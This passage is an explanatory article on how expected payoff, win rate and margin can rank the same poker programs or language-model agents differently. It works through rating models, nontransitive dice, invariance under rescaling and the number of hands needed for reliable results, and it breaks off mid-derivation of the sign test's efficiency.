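# How the choice of scoring rule changes strategic-game leaderboards: expected payoff, win rate and margin

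## What a game leaderboard measures: the three scoring rules defined

A game leaderboard ranks players by the results of games they have played against each other. The players may be people, but artificial intelligence researchers also run leaderboards for poker programs and, more recently, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use the rankings to compare agents (anything that chooses moves in a game), and sometimes to argue that one agent is the better strategist in general. Every ranking depends on a scoring rule, the whole procedure that turns game results into an order. Some rules rank agents by how much they win, others by how often they win, and others by how far they finish ahead of their opponents.

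An invented tournament shows how the scoring rules can rank the same players differently. Three poker programs, Finch, Heron and Wren, play heads-up (one against one), and each pair plays 100 hands. Finch wins 60 hands against Heron and ends 20 chips up. Against Wren, Finch wins 65 hands and ends 100 chips up. Heron wins only 45 hands against Wren, but those hands have the bigger pots, and it ends 300 chips up.

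| Agent | Hands won (of 200) | Win rate | Net chips | Expected payoff (chips per hand) | Mean margin (chips per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch | 125 | 62.5% | +120 | +0.60 | +1.20 |
| Heron | 85 | 42.5% | +280 | +1.40 | +2.80 |
| Wren | 90 | 45.0% | −400 | −2.00 | −4.00 |

Expected payoff is the average amount an agent gains per game, in the game's own units (here, chips). Win rate is the share of games, matches or series an agent wins, whatever the size of each win. Margin is an agent's payoff minus its opponent's payoff in the same game. Heron leads on expected payoff, and Finch leads on win rate. The same split occurs in real tournaments. In the two-player limit event of the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008), the program that won the most chips beat only four of its eight opponents.

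Poker writers often say "win rate" when they mean chips won per hand, which can be confusing because that quantity is an expected payoff. The usual unit is bb/100, the number of big blinds won per hundred hands. The big blind (bb) is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put strong professionals at around 5 bb/100, which is 5 chips a hand if the big blind is 100 chips. Older work on limit poker, where bets come in fixed sizes, uses small bets per hand instead.

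### Zero-sum games, hidden cards and equilibrium

Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs don't have to cancel out, so both players can gain or both can lose, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a car. Poker becomes general-sum when a casino takes a cut of each pot, because the two players together lose that amount.

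Poker also involves chance, because the shuffle determines the cards, and imperfect information, meaning that players must act without seeing everything relevant. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, explains that a player knows her own cards and the betting so far, but cannot distinguish between two situations that differ only in her opponent's cards.

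Against hidden cards a predictable player gives information away, so good strategies mix their actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one that guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent. The value has a standard definition, which *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) sets out. If u₁(s₁, s₂) is player 1's expected payoff when the players use strategies s₁ and s₂, then

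v = max over s₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(s₁, s₂) = min over s₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, s₂).

The first expression is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee. The second is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to. By the minimax theorem, the two are equal. In heads-up poker, when players alternate seats, this value is zero by symmetry, so an equilibrium player at worst breaks even in the long run.

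Exploitability is how far an agent's expected payoff falls below the game's value when it plays the opponent best suited to beating it. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. Provost and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show how this differs from ordinary results. Against an equilibrium opponent, who picks each move with equal probability, every move has an expected payoff of zero, so a player who always throws rock breaks even on average. The same player loses every game to someone who always throws paper. An agent can therefore break even against an equilibrium opponent and still be highly exploitable.

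Rubin and Watson (2011) explain in *Computer poker* that an equilibrium strategy guards against the worst-case opponent, so it wins less from weak opponents than a strategy that exploits their mistakes. But the exploiting strategy can itself be exploited. Finch's results look like equilibrium play and Heron's like exploitation, and much of the disagreement between scoring rules depends on which of the two a tournament rewards.

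### Where margin adds something and where it does not

In the table, each figure for mean margin is exactly twice the expected payoff beside it. This is true of every two-player zero-sum game. If the payoffs in one hand are u₁ and u₂, then u₂ = −u₁, and the margin is

u₁ − u₂ = u₁ − (−u₁) = 2u₁.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament of language models playing computer-generated betting games. In its example, a player who wins 3 chips has a margin of 6, because the opponent loses 3. The margin is always twice the payoff, so average margin and average payoff rank the players in the same order.

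The doubling also occurs in the duplicate deal, a standard way to reduce luck in poker tests. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes it with two players, Alice and Bob, who play a hand and then replay it with seats and cards swapped. To score Alice, the organisers subtract Bob's result in each seat from hers and average the two differences. If Alice wins *a* chips in the first seat and Bob wins *b* chips when he sits there, her score is *a* − *b*. Her total winnings over the two hands are also *a* − *b*, so her payoff per hand is half her duplicate score.

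The designer of a heads-up poker leaderboard therefore doesn't need to choose between ranking by chips and ranking by margin, but still has to decide whether a large win should count for more than a small one.

In general-sum games, however, the outcome with the higher payoff can have the lower margin. Suppose a seller can steer a negotiation towards a contract worth 6 to her and 8 to the buyer, or towards one worth 4 to her and 1 to the buyer. The first gives her the higher payoff but a margin of −2. The second gives her a margin of +3, so she would rank higher on a margin leaderboard by choosing it, although it leaves both sides worse off.

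In a zero-sum game like three-handed poker, a third player can also break the equivalence between payoff and margin, but only if margin means the lead over one particular rival, such as the best of the others. Margin over the opponents' average is still a fixed multiple of payoff. If an agent wins *u* chips, its two opponents average −*u*/2, so its margin is 1.5*u*. (With *n* players, the multiple is *n*/(*n* − 1).) Measured against the best opponent, an agent that wins 10 chips while a rival wins 12 and the third player loses 22 has a margin of −2. If it wins only 4 chips and the others lose 2 each, its margin is +6.

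In other games, the players score points and aim to finish ahead. Hardly anyone would rank football teams by goals scored alone, because a team that loses 5–4 has scored more than one that wins 1–0. The realistic choice is between ranking by margin, which football calls goal difference, and ranking by wins. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) notes that many tournament formats count only the win, draw or loss, not the point difference.

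### The choices inside a scoring rule

A scoring rule specifies whether to measure chips or wins, what counts as one result, and how to combine results against different opponents.

The unit can be a hand, a match or a series. In the event Littman and Zinkevich describe in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, a match ran to 1,000 hands and a series to 12,000. The program with the higher winnings over the series won it, so one win was based on the sum of 12,000 payoffs. Win rate depends heavily on the unit. If the unit is a hand, Heron comes last in the invented tournament, below even Wren, which loses chips to everyone. If the unit is a 100-hand match, Finch has two wins, Heron one and Wren none. Expected payoff gives the same order with either unit, provided all matches are the same length.

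*DeepStack* (2017), the paper on an expert-level poker program, explains that competitions reset both players' stacks after every hand so that each hand is an independent sample of the same game. Poker researchers can treat the hand as a unit only because of this convention. Without the reset, a player who had lost heavily would have fewer chips to bet on the next hand, and the match would be the more natural unit.

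The main options for the measure are the raw amount, a capped amount, and a bare win or loss. AAAI, the artificial-intelligence society that hosted the early poker competitions, leaned towards amounts in its call for the 2010 event, which listed "the desire to maximize utility instead of simply winning" among the features that set poker apart. If no match can count for more than 100 chips, Heron's total falls to 80 and Finch, still on 120, takes the lead. Heron leads only when the cap is above 140. A cap of a single chip gives totals of +2, 0 and −2, which are wins minus losses. Raw chips and match wins are thus the two ends of one scale, and an organiser can set the cap anywhere between them.

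The last choice is how to combine results against different opponents. Total bankroll ranks agents by chips won, summed over all opponents, and puts Heron first. Counting the opponents an agent has beaten puts Finch first. Instant runoff removes the agent with the lowest total, recomputes the totals among those left, and repeats. Wren goes out first, so Heron's winnings from Wren no longer count. In the second round Finch has +20 and Heron has −20, so Finch wins. Published instant-runoff scores need careful reading for this reason. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) lists each program's average against only the opponents that placed above it, while its bankroll figures average over the whole field.

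Instant runoff can be used with either measure. In 2008 the poker competition applied it to wins and losses in the two-player limit event and to chips in the no-limit event. A disagreement between two leaderboards is therefore little evidence about the effect of scoring by chips rather than wins, unless both leaderboards use the same unit and treat opponents the same way.

### Ratings and rank correlation

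Adding up results is reasonably fair when every agent has met every other equally often. Many leaderboards have gaps in the schedule, so an agent that happened to meet weak opponents would look stronger than it is. Rating models correct for this by also estimating the strength of the opponents.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent one strength number so that differences in strength predict who beats whom. If agents *i* and *j* have strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, then

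P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to the 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. This classical form uses only wins and losses. Fitting it to the 300 invented hands gives Finch a strength of 0.34, Wren −0.14 and Heron −0.20. When every agent plays every other agent equally often, as here, the fitted strengths always follow the order of games won. One number per agent cannot reproduce every pairing exactly, so the model predicts that Finch beats Heron in 63% of hands, while the actual figure was 60%.

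Elo ratings, familiar from chess, rest on the same curve but change after each game. The expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the game, A's rating moves by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K at 20, a player who stands 200 points above her opponent has an expected score of 0.76, so she gains about 5 points by winning and drops about 15 by losing. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) shows that Elo's winning probability is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry odds. The size of the win never enters. As Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, put it, the victor collects the same bounty for beating a team by 1 point or by 10.

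Several authors have therefore put margins into the model. Shadarevian and colleagues, who had told their language models to maximise expected chips, fit the equation

y = αᵢ − αⱼ + ε,

where y is the chip margin in one match, αᵢ and αⱼ are strengths in chips per game, and ε is noise. On the invented hands this gives Heron 1.87, Finch 0.80 and Wren −2.67, the same order as total bankroll. It also predicts that Heron will beat Finch by a margin of about one chip per hand, when in fact Finch came out ahead of Heron. Heron's large winnings from Wren have raised its strength against everybody. Margin ratings have another odd property, which *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* points out: a player can win narrowly against a much weaker opponent and lose rating points, because the model expected a bigger win.

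Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deviation Ratings* that Elo is defined only for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. A plain average of payoffs is also defined for general-sum games with any number of players.

Comparing the leaderboards that two rules produce calls for a measure of agreement. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 saying how closely two rankings agree, with 1 for identical orders and −1 for exact reversal. In Spearman's version, *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks, *n* is the number of agents, and

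ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The formula holds when there are no ties. If there are ties, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks replaces it, as *RedactionBench* (2026) explains. The invented programs rank Heron, Finch, Wren by chips and Finch, Wren, Heron by hands won. The squared differences between these rankings are 4, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. The ranking by matches won is Finch, Heron, Wren, which has a correlation of +0.5 with the chip ranking.

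The same ρ can mean different amounts of movement in lists of different lengths. When Shadarevian and colleagues refitted their ranking of twelve models on wins instead of chip margins, the correlation between the two orders was 0.77. By the formula for ρ, that corresponds to a typical shift of a little over two places per model. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which compares rankings of 30 coding agents before and after harder tests were added, finds a correlation of 0.79, but in this longer list the typical shift is between five and six places. ρ also gives no special weight to first place. If two rules rank twelve agents identically except that the top two are swapped, ρ is still 0.993, even though the winner is different.

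## Why the rules can disagree: the mathematics

Two scoring rules can rank the same agents differently even if no agent changes how it plays. What matters then is each agent's payoff distribution, meaning the amounts it can win or lose and how likely each one is. (Agents that know the rule may also adapt their play to it, which is a separate source of disagreement.)

### Small wins and large losses

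Take an agent that wins 1 chip in 70% of its games and loses 3 chips in the other 30%. Its expected payoff is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 chips per game,

so it wins most of its games and still loses chips. In general, an agent that either wins *w* chips or loses *l* has to win more than *l*/(*w* + *l*) of its games to make a profit. With these amounts the threshold is 75%.

The figures could describe a bluff, a bet on a weak hand made in the hope that the opponent folds. Counted from the moment of the bet, a bluff of 3 chips at a pot of 1 chip gains 1 if the opponent folds and loses 3 if the opponent calls and wins, so the bluff must succeed three times in four to break even. An agent that bluffs too often wins many small pots and gives the chips back in a few large ones. An agent that folds everything except its best hands instead takes many small losses and has a few big wins.

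Statisticians call such lopsided distributions skewed. Ties aside, a win rate above one half means that the median payoff, the middle value when the payoffs are sorted, is positive. The expected payoff is the mean. In a symmetric distribution the median and mean are equal, so an agent that wins most of its games also makes a profit on average. In a skewed distribution they can differ. The bluffing agent, for example, has a median payoff of +1 and a mean of −0.2.

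Alon's *Poker, Chance and Skill* solves some simplified versions of poker that show where scoring rules start to give different results. In the simplest version, two players each receive a random number between 0 and 1 and simultaneously decide whether to fold or bet one chip. If both bet, the higher number wins. Alice is skilled, and Bob bets or folds at random. Alice's best reply is to bet when her number is at least 1/2, which wins her a chip in 3/16 of the hands and loses her one in 1/16. Every win and every loss is one chip, so scoring by chips and scoring by wins can't give different results.

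Alon then adds a forced bet. One player puts in 1 chip before the deal, and a full bet is 3 chips. When Alice posts the forced bet and plays her best strategy against Bob, in an average 144 hands she wins 3 chips in 35, loses 3 chips in 25, loses 1 chip by folding in 12, and breaks even in 72. She loses more hands than she wins, 37 against 35, yet gains an average of 1/8 of a chip per hand, because about a third of her losses are folds that lose only 1 chip. When Bob posts the forced bet, she wins five times as many hands as she loses. Over both seats together, she is the better player by both measures.

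Among real players the disagreement can be larger. *Social and Psychological Challenges of Poker* (Siler, 2010) analysed about 27 million online hands and found that players who won a larger share of their hands tended to make less money. The relationship was strongest at small stakes, where players had more trouble weighing frequent small gains against occasional large losses. *Time* magazine gave the example of a player who wins a dozen $50 pots and then loses one worth $1,000.

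Win rate and payoff can disagree partly because someone who plays more hands at a table with several players will win more hands, including many that it would have been cheaper to fold. *Variance for 3-6 hold'em* (Maurer, 1994) gives figures for people who played over an internet chat network at tables of seven or more. A player called "rodney" won only 7.5% of his hands and made 0.35 small bets per hand, while another, given the pseudonym "loser9", won 16.7% and lost 0.11 small bets per hand. But these are extreme cases, and across Maurer's lists the share of hands won was only weakly related to profit. The ten most profitable players won 11.8% of their hands on average and the ten least profitable won 12.5%, and one of the losing players won even fewer hands than rodney.

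### Long matches: the mean against the spread

The total payoff over many games decides who wins a match. The agent that wins 70% of its single games must win at least 76 to finish a 100-game match ahead, which it does only about 11% of the time.

The general formula takes a few steps to derive. Let μ be an agent's mean payoff per hand and σ the standard deviation, which measures how widely its payoffs spread around the mean. If hands are independent, the total after *N* hands has mean *N*μ. Variances add, so the total has variance *N*σ² and standard deviation σ√*N*. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent payoffs approximately follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The chance of finishing ahead is therefore the chance that a normal variable with this mean and standard deviation is above zero:

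P(ahead after *N* hands) ≈ Φ(*N*μ / (σ√*N*)) = Φ(μ√*N* / σ).

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is below *z*. For the 70% agent, the formula gives 14% at 100 games, which is slightly too high because the formula effectively counts half of the exact ties as wins.

Alon applies the same reasoning to Alice and Bob. In the version without a forced bet, Alice's payoff per hand has a mean of 1/8 and a standard deviation of √15/8, so her chance of not being ahead after *N* hands is about Φ(−√(*N*/15)). That is 2.3% after 60 hands and less than 1 in 30,000 after 240.

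For a fixed match length, the only thing in the formula that differs between agents is μ/σ. Match wins therefore rank agents by their mean divided by their standard deviation, whereas expected payoff ranks them by the mean alone. Suppose agents A and B each play a series of matches against the same opponent. A wins 5 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 60 bb per 100 hands. B wins 8 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 120. A match of 10,000 hands contains 100 blocks of 100 hands, so the chances of finishing ahead are

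A: Φ(5 × √100 / 60) = Φ(0.83) ≈ 0.80

B: Φ(8 × √100 / 120) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75.

B wins an average of 800 big blinds per match and A only 500, but A wins more matches.

| Hands per match | A finishes ahead | B finishes ahead | A's mean winnings (bb) | B's mean winnings (bb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.3% | 52.7% | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 50 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 79.8% | 74.8% | 500 | 800 |
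| 100,000 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50,000 | 80,000 |

A's lead in match wins peaks at 5.4 percentage points, at around 18,000 hands. It shrinks in longer matches because both agents win nearly all of them. In the limit, win rate depends only on the sign of an agent's mean, and is 100% if the mean is positive and 0% if it is negative. An agent that beats the opponent by 1 bb/100 then scores the same as one that beats it by 50, even though the gap in chips keeps growing in proportion to the number of hands.

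Maurer's figures for his ten most profitable players show how much reordering this can cause with real payoffs. Ranking them by mean divided by standard deviation, instead of by mean alone, moves the player "jims" from fourth to first and "why2" from sixth to last. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.62. These players sat at full tables with changing opponents, so the new order only indicates who would have won the most long matches.

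Researchers sometimes choose the ratio on purpose. In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) ranked online players first by bb/100 and then by the mean divided by its standard error. The second measure is μ√*N*/σ, the expression inside Φ in the match formula, except that *N* is the number of hands each player played. They objected to bb/100 because the more adventurous of two equally profitable players is more likely to end up at the top or the bottom of the list. Of the players in the top tenth by bb/100 in one half-year, 13.6% were in the top tenth in the next, compared with 20.7% under the second measure. Some of that improvement comes from how the second measure treats estimation error for players with few hands, so it does not show that low-variance players are more skilled.

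B ranks above A again if wins are counted by comparing the two agents' totals. Suppose each plays 10,000 hands against the common opponent, and the point goes to whichever wins more chips. B's average lead is 300 big blinds. If the two results are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(600² + 1,200²), or about 1,342. B therefore takes the point with probability Φ(300/1,342), about 59%, even though A beats the opponent more often. Organisers who rank by wins should therefore specify whether an agent has to beat the common opponent or the other agent's total.

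### Cycles

When totals are independent and close to normal, the agent with the higher mean is always more likely to win a comparison like the judge's. When payoffs are concentrated on a few values, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, with A favoured over B, B over C, and C over A. The standard example is a set of four dice invented by the statistician Bradley Efron. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) lists their faces. Two players each choose a die and throw it, and the higher number wins.

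| Die | Faces | Mean | Beats, in 2/3 of throws | Average win rate against the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 | Z | 48.1% |
| X | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.00 | W | 50.0% |
| Y | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 | X | 51.9% |
| Z | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | Y | 50.0% |

Z always shows 3, so W beats it whenever W shows 4, which is on four of its six faces. Z beats Y whenever Y shows 2, also on four of six faces. Y beats X if Y shows 6 (probability 1/3), or if Y shows 2 and X shows 1 (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), for a total of 2/3. X beats W if X shows 5 (1/2), or if X shows 1 and W shows 0 (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6), also 2/3 in total. Each die loses to another in the set, so none of them beats all the rest.

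W beats Z although W has the lower mean. Suppose the loser pays the winner the difference between the two numbers. Z then pays W 1 chip in two-thirds of throws and collects 3 chips in the other third, so it gains 1/3 of a chip per throw on average, which is the difference between the two means. With these stakes, expected payoffs always follow the order of the means and cannot form a cycle, so the cycle comes entirely from ignoring the size of each win.

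Averaging each die's win rate over the three others also removes the circle, and in this case it gives the same order as the means. A longer match removes the circle too, and two throws per match are enough to put Y first and W last. If each player throws twice and adds the numbers, Z totals 6 every time, while W totals 8 with probability 4/9 and otherwise 4 or 0, so Z now beats W with probability 5/9. Y now beats Z, Y still beats X and X still beats W, each also with probability 5/9.

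Longer matches don't always settle the ranking if the means are equal. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) cites a theorem by Buhler, Graham and Hales that, for any number of dice, there is a set whose summed throws produce every possible pattern of pairwise wins infinitely often as the number of throws grows. The means must be equal, because otherwise the die with the higher mean would be the more likely winner in every sufficiently long match.

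The underlying result is older than the dice. According to *Intransitive Dice* (2013), Steinhaus and Trybuła showed in a short note of 1959, without mentioning dice, that three independent random quantities can each be more likely than not to exceed the next in a circle. Martin Gardner made Efron's dice famous in his 1970 column. Later work established how strong such a circle can be. With *n* quantities, Vuksanovic and Hildebrand report, the weakest link can have a probability of at most

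π_*n* = 1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(*n* + 2))).

When independent random quantities form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least p, the largest possible p is 0.618 for three quantities and 2/3 for four. Efron's four dice reach that maximum. The maximum stays below 3/4 however many quantities there are.

The bound gives a rough test for real tournaments. Suppose three programs each win 70% of their matches against the next in a circle. No set of independent scores, one per program, could produce that result, because 0.70 is above the bound of 0.618. The programs' strategies must be interacting, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper always beats rock. The expected payoffs in that game also form a circle, and scoring by chips instead of wins would not remove it.

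How common cycles are depends on what one picks at random. If one picks the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A at random, all three exceed one half in 12.5% of cases. But Vuksanovic and Hildebrand calculate that only about 1.1% of all triples both meet this condition and can arise from independent quantities. *Intransitive Dice* conjectures that for randomly chosen many-sided dice with the same average, every pattern of pairwise wins becomes equally likely. Two of the eight patterns for three dice are cycles, so a quarter of such sets would be cyclic. Cycles are therefore more of a concern among agents of nearly equal strength than in a field with large gaps.

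### Winning a pair and winning a crowd

An agent that beats each rival one-on-one can be the least likely to come first when they all play together. The statistician Colin Blyth gave an example in a 1972 talk. Cherry's *Apple Pie Paradox* retells it with three pies that a diner rates from 1 to 6. The apple pie always gets 3. The blueberry pie gets 1 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49. The cherry pie gets 2 with probability 0.56, and 4 or 6 with probability 0.22 each.

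| Comparison | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Cherry (3.32) | Apple (3.00) | Blueberry (2.96) |
| Pairs | Apple (beats both others) | Cherry (beats blueberry) | Blueberry (beats neither) |
| Best of all three | Blueberry (38.2%) | Cherry (33.2%) | Apple (28.6%) |

Apple beats blueberry 51% of the time and cherry 56% of the time. But it finishes first only when both of the others do badly at once, which happens with probability 0.51 × 0.56, or 28.6%. Blueberry loses to apple slightly more than half the time and to cherry more often still, but when it scores 5, it usually beats both. Ranking the three by pairwise wins gives the reverse of ranking them by first places, and ranking them by mean score gives a third order.

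The same effect appears in larger fields. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) considers forecasters who answer 100 questions. A forecaster whose typical error is 5 percentage points smaller than a rival's has about a 75% chance of scoring better. Yet the winner of a tournament with many entrants is often not among the most accurate forecasters, because with enough weaker entrants, one of them is likely to have an unusually good run. A poker leaderboard that counts first places at large tables or in large tournaments has the same problem, while one that counts heads-up wins favours steadier agents.

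The scores so far have been independent, but duplicate deals make them dependent because different agents play the same cards. Suppose there are six equally likely deals, on which one program wins 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 chips, and another wins 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1. Their payoff distributions are identical, with a mean of 3.5 chips, but the second program does better on five of the six deals. De Santis and Spizzichino (2020), in *Construction of Aggregation Paradoxes Through Load-Sharing Dependence Models*, prove that this kind of dependence permits any pattern of winners across pairs and larger groups, so the pairwise results put no limit on who wins a larger contest. They show how to construct random quantities in which one item is the favourite in every pair and the least likely winner in every larger group.

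### What survives a change of scale

All the disagreements above depend on how much the size of a payoff matters. We can see what each rule assumes by changing the scale on which payoffs are measured and checking whether the ranking changes.

A ranking by expected payoff stays the same if every amount *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive and the same *a* and *b* for everyone. No other change of scale is safe. To see why, suppose that one agent always wins *y* chips, while another wins *x* with probability *p* and *z* otherwise, where *px* + (1 − *p*)*z* = *y*. They tie on expected payoff. If a new scale *u* preserves all rankings, ties included, then

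*u*(*y*) = *p* *u*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*z*).

This can hold for every such mixture only if the graph of *u* is a straight line.

A single win is much more robust. If one player finishes with 40 chips and the other with 10, any increasing transformation, such as taking square roots or squaring, leaves the same player ahead. A match win is robust in this way only when the transformation is applied to the final totals. Taking square roots of the pots before adding them up may change who wins the match.

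Saari (1986), in *The Source of Some Paradoxes from Social Choice and Probability*, shows that such transformations can reverse a ranking by expected payoff. Two players throw loaded dice, and the loser pays the difference between the two numbers, with that difference raised to some power. Raising the power changes the stakes but never the winner of a throw. Suppose one die always shows 3, and the other shows 4 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25. The second die wins 75% of throws. If the loser pays the plain difference, the second die's expected payoff is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = +0.25. If the loser pays the square of the difference, it is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so the first die now has the higher expected payoff.

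Saari proves that, for powers 1, 2, 3 and 4, one can choose in advance which die has the higher expected payoff under each power, and separately which die wins more throws, and then load the dice to produce all five results. The proof starts from a pair of dice that tie on every comparison and shows that small changes in the loading can break each tie in either direction, independently of the others. The reversals therefore persist when the probabilities change slightly.

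| Measure | What can change without moving the ranking | What it assumes about chips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | One linear rescaling for everybody | A chip counts the same in every hand, match and pairing |
| Match wins | Any increasing transformation of the final totals | Chips add up within a match, but the size of the final lead means nothing |
| Hand wins | Any increasing transformation of each hand's result | Only who came out ahead in the hand matters |

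Ranking by expected payoff makes sense only if everyone plays for comparable stakes. If B's matches used blinds half the size, its expected payoff in the original units would fall to 4 bb/100, below A's 5, while its chance of winning each match would stay the same. The same problem arises when a leaderboard averages several games. An agent that gains 2 points per round in one game and loses 1 in another averages +0.5, ahead of a rival that breaks even in both. If the designer of the second game had tripled all its scores, the same agent would average −0.5 and fall behind the rival. Counting wins avoids this problem but treats a narrow win in one game as equal to a large win in another.

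The main theoretical argument for expected payoff comes from expected-utility theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of a numerical utility. Two such utilities describe the same preferences only if one is a linear rescaling of the other, and the same kind of rescaling leaves rankings by expected payoff unchanged. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. A person who always picks the likelier winner from each pair of Efron's dice breaks this condition.

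However, the theorem concerns utilities, and chips are utilities only if an extra chip is worth as much to a player who is far ahead as to one who is far behind. That is a reasonable assumption for cash games at modest stakes, and Alon describes the aim of hold'em as maximising expected net winnings, not the number of pots won. Alon also notes that most entrants in poker tournaments usually receive nothing, so players may need a different strategy than in a cash game. If a match is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, win rate is an expected utility, and against a fixed opponent it ranks agents without cycles. Under the theorem, an organiser should average whatever is at stake, so averaging chips rather than wins is justified only when players are playing for chips.

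Some authors also question whether transitivity should be required. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, describe a fund manager who rewards a broker for choosing whichever portfolio earns more. One portfolio pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise, another pays $3 million for certain, and a third pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. All three have an expected value of $3 million, but the first will probably earn more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. John Pratt considered it unreasonable to choose the probable winner in such cases. Butler and Pogrebna defend it, as Blyth did, partly because businesses use such incentives.

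They also offered 100 students choices between pairs of lotteries. In the most striking set, one lottery paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, another paid £10 for certain, and a third paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. About 60% of the students chose in a circle, and 26% chose in the same circle when asked again. But the most common circle ran in the opposite direction to the one that would result from always choosing the lottery more likely to pay more. The experiment is therefore evidence against transitivity as a description of human choice, but it gives little support to scoring games by wins, because most of these students were not simply choosing the likelier winner.

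## How many games each rule needs: sampling error and luck

In the examples so far, each agent's payoff distribution was known. A real leaderboard has only a sample of games, so two rankings can also disagree because luck put agents in the wrong order on one of them. Playing more games tends to remove disagreements caused by luck and makes those caused by the scoring rules clearer.

### From standard deviation to number of hands

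If payoffs have a standard deviation of σ per hand, the average over *N* independent hands has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of σ/√*N*. About 95% of the time, the average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true expected payoff. Estimating expected payoff to within ±*h* at 95% confidence therefore takes

*N* = (1.96σ / *h*)² hands.

Suppose σ is 10 bb and the target is ±5 bb/100, which is 0.05 bb per hand. Then

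*N* = (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)² = 392² ≈ 154,000.

Halving the error takes four times as many hands, about 615,000. Over 154,000 hands, an agent with a true edge of 5 bb/100, roughly what strong professionals win, would get a statistically significant result only half the time, because its sample average would otherwise fall below the 5 needed for significance. An 80% chance of detecting that edge takes about 314,000 hands.

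Measured standard deviations vary widely. Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, give about 6 small bets per hand as typical of limit hold'em, where a small bet equals the big blind. Results vary more in no-limit hold'em, where players can bet their whole stack. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had a simple no-limit program play a million hands against itself and measured a standard deviation of 25.96 chips, or 13 big blinds, per hand. The published version of that paper (2018) reports that DeepStack's result over 44,852 hands against professionals had a 95% interval of ±22 bb/100, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand.

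| Match | Standard deviation (bb per hand) | Hands needed for ±5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, equilibrium-based program against itself | 4.7 | 34,000 |
| Limit, typical | 6 | 55,000 |
| Limit, always call against always raise | 6.9 | 72,000 |
| No-limit, simple program against itself | 13.0 | 259,000 |
| No-limit, DeepStack against professionals | about 24 | about 870,000 |

Luck alone can produce a convincing lead, as in the match between a program that always calls and one that always raises. Neither program folds, so one wins 7 small bets on every hand that isn't a tie, and both have an expected payoff of zero. Yet in each of Billings and Kan's first two runs of 100,000 hands, one program finished ahead by more than 0.025 small bets per hand. During one stretch of 10,000 hands, that program gained about 0.25 per hand, or 25 bb/100. The standard error over 100,000 hands is 0.022, so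 neither final result was unusual.

### Counting wins against averaging amounts

Suppose payoffs are symmetric around a small positive mean μ, and let *f*(0) be the height of their probability density at its centre. After *N* results, the average payoff is expected to be μ√*N*/σ standard errors above zero. The chance of a win is about 1/2 + *f*(0)μ, and the share of wins has a standard error of about 1/(2√*N*), so the share should be 2*f*(0)μ√*N* standard errors above one half. The square of the ratio between these two numbers is the relative efficiency of counting wins, which statisticians call the sign test:

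efficiency = 4*f*(0)²σ².

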